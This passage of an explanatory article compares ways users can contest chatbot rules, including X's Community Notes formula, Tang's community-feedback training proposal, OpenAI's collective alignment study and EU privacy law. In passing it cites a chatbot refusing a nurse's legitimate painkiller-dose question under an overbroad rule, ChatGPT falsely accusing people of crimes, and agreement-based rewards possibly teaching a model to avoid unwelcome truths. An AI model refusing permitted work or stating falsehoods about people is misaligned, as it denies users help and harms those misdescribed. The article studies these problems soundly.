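For note A, the formula predicts 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller one, which matches their ratings. In this example, *i*ₙ is 0.2 less than the average of the two groups' approval rates, so the ten raters have as much influence as the 90. Note B wins despite having less support overall, because both groups like it.

X's software also penalises large values when it fits the formula, which would lower both scores but change neither verdict. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of *i*ₙ but only 0.03 times the square of *f*ₙ, so explaining a high rating by viewpoint adds less penalty than explaining it by helpfulness. If only the group of 90 has rated a note, and all of them found it helpful, *i*ₙ and *f*ₙ together have to account for the remaining 0.8. The penalty is lowest when *f*ₙ is five times as large as *i*ₙ, which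 makes *i*ₙ about 0.13. More helpful ratings from the same group wouldn't get the note published.

This makes the programme hard for one side to control, but it measures agreement rather than accuracy. If 95% of one group and 20% of the other find an accurate note helpful, *i*ₙ is 0.375 and the public never sees the note. The formula also gives each rater a single viewpoint number. According to X's documentation, this avoids overfitting, but a single scale can miss disagreements that don't follow the main political divide.

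Outsiders can check the decisions about notes because X publishes the code and data. *Request a Note* (2025) reran the process and got the same status as X for 99.7% of notes. OpenAI's users can't check its reward models this way.

### How fast notes appear, and how many

Users from both sides have to rate a note helpful before X can publish it, and a misleading post can spread in the meantime. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, identifies this delay as a drawback. It also points out that the formula can't help when nobody writes a note on a post. X now lets users request a note. The study cites early research showing that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least in some subjects.

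Most Community Notes on X are never shown to the public. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024, and warns that contributors may leave if X publishes few of their notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) adds that the formula for selecting notes also helps determine which contributors influence public debate. A low publication rate isn't necessarily a fault, since many notes may be poor, but it can also mean that accurate corrections stay hidden.

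### Tang's proposal for AI

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, wants AI developers to adopt the same principle. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Tang proposes Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people with opposing views find reasonable. Tang would use it for assistants tuned to the history, dialect and norms of a particular community.

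Tang's main example is Taiwan's response to scam advertisements. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random people, and 447 who together resembled the population discussed the problem in groups of ten. Parliament then passed new laws with unanimous support, and Tang says the advertisements were gone by 2025. Tang worked on the response, so this is not an independent account. The example supports citizens' panels more than training on ratings, because the 447 people could question each other and change their minds, which contributors rating notes separately can't do in the same way.

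Parts of Tang's proposal already exist. Tang points out that outside AI models can draft Community Notes on X and receive people's ratings. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) used *i*ₙ to measure how helpful successive versions of such notes were.

Chatbot answers are harder to judge than notes because thousands of people can rate the same note, whereas most answers appear in only one private chat. A company would need users' permission to show their chats to raters, or would have to write typical examples for them to rate. X can leave a disputed post without a note, but a chatbot has to give some answer even when people disagree. If a reward depended only on agreement between people on opposing sides, training could teach a model to avoid accurate statements that one side dislikes.

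Tang also wants developers to publish their rules and have chatbots cite the rule behind an answer. Whatever voting system a company used, the nurse could then dispute the overdose rule instead of guessing why the chatbot refused.

### OpenAI asks the public about its rules

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, a document that defines how the company wants its models to behave (OpenAI, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared this document with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all had to be able to read English.

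Anthropic had tried something similar in 2023 with Collective Constitutional AI. Members of the public proposed rules in their own words and voted on them, which produced the 75 principles that Sana and colleagues later used. Anthropic decided what to do with these principles. It trained an experimental model on them, and in 2024 it added one, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for Claude 3.

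OpenAI's participants judged answers instead. Each reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. They also scored criteria that OpenAI wrote and added their own. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a random ranking if OpenAI counted pairs of answers. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

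The 80% figure depends on how GPT-5 interpreted the Model Spec. Different readers could, for example, apply the rule that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" in different ways. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 on data about people's preferences, so it may have favoured popular answers even when the rules didn't. Some of the public's agreement may therefore be with GPT-5 rather than with the rules.

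OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, which a model then checked against the participants' explanations. In one conversation, the researcher noticed that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response from a much larger group of participants.

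Staff then reviewed the proposals. OpenAI adopted some for the next release of the Model Spec, postponed others, and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It was less willing to change the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules. Much of its explanation for the proposals it didn't adopt concerns two areas, political persuasion and erotica. Participants considered each prompt on its own, so someone who approved of a persuasive political message didn't have to consider what would happen if a campaign sent millions of them. Those who approved of erotica weren't asked to weigh children's safety or emotional dependence.

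These are good reasons not to treat the rankings as a vote. But OpenAI could have explained these concerns to the participants and asked whether they still wanted the change. It didn't show them the final proposals, and it acknowledges that it may have misread their views. In earlier pilot studies, OpenAI had asked a similar number of people to review proposed rules as well as answers.

Collective alignment let members of the public influence the Model Spec, but only if OpenAI had recruited them, and only on prompts it had chosen. A user with a complaint about a different rule couldn't use the process to demand a decision. OpenAI published the participants' responses as a dataset, so others can check whether its changes to the Model Spec reflect them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in.

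### Communities that already settle disputes

*Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* (Zent, Khadar and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should work with groups that already have ways to discuss rules, such as Wikipedia's editors or the members of a Reddit forum. The paper counts the members of OpenAI's developer forum as such a group. It excludes ChatGPT's users because they share a product but not an identity or a set of norms.

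In one hypothetical example, members of a mental health support forum disagree about which posts are dangerous. A survey might show only that some want more safety and others more openness. In a discussion, members might agree to add a warning to posts about past struggles and to remove posts that encourage self-harm. Developers could build that distinction into a moderation model, test it on the forum and let members revise the rule after seeing the model's mistakes.

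This would let people explain their objections, hear replies and watch the model change. But the example is hypothetical, and *Online Communities as Collaborative Testbeds for Collective Alignment* is a position paper that reports no experiment. Zent and colleagues concede that active members and organisers may dominate while people who mostly read go unheard. Open discussions can also attract people who want to sabotage the training data. Combining the conclusions of many communities in one general chatbot is also difficult.

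Zent and colleagues insist that communities must be free to refuse to take part. In 2025, members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum for debate, learned that researchers had posted AI-generated comments there without permission. Zent and colleagues also argue that taking part is work, and that researchers should pay for it where appropriate.

### What the law adds

Some users have a legal right to object, but it covers few disputes with chatbots. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask a company to correct or erase false personal data about them, and the company normally has a month to respond. If it refuses, they can complain to a data protection authority, which can order a correction. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed such a complaint in March 2025 for a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. In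 an earlier case, noyb said that OpenAI had offered to block information about a public figure but claimed it couldn't correct his date of birth. The regulation doesn't cover errors about anything other than personal data, such as a painkiller's maximum dose. The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on high-risk AI systems, for example in hiring, but an ordinary chatbot answer isn't such a decision. In the United States people can sue for defamation, though in May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement.

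### Does any consumer chatbot offer all five?

| Procedure | Who may object | Reason needed? | Who decides | Reply? | Can the model change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down in ChatGPT | Any user | No | OpenAI | Rarely | Yes, in later training |
| Argument with a companion | Any user | No | Nobody | Yes, from the chatbot | Only within the chat |
| WeAudit | Study participants | Yes | Developers | From other users | Only if developers act |
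| Community Notes | Contributors | Yes, in the note | Raters, by a public formula | A published status | No, it adds context to posts |
| Collective alignment | People OpenAI recruited | Yes | OpenAI staff | Only a general report | Yes, through the Model Spec |
| Gemini's personal-data requests | People with a legal right | Yes | Google, then a regulator | Yes | Google may correct the output |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have not published any procedure for their consumer chatbots that lets users dispute an ordinary answer, give a reason, learn who decided and why, and get the model changed if the objection is right. Google's process for personal data comes closest, but it covers only false statements about the person who complains. The #keep4o campaigners got a reply and a change from OpenAI, but they had to protest publicly to get them.

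Many complaints concern the same rule, so a company could answer them together even if it can't answer hundreds of millions of users one by one. If 5,000 nurses and carers objected to the painkiller refusal, the company could group their reports into one case, ask pharmacists to review it and publish a decision with reasons. If the pharmacists found the rule too broad, the company could rewrite it and add the nurse's question to the tests that every later version of the model has to pass.
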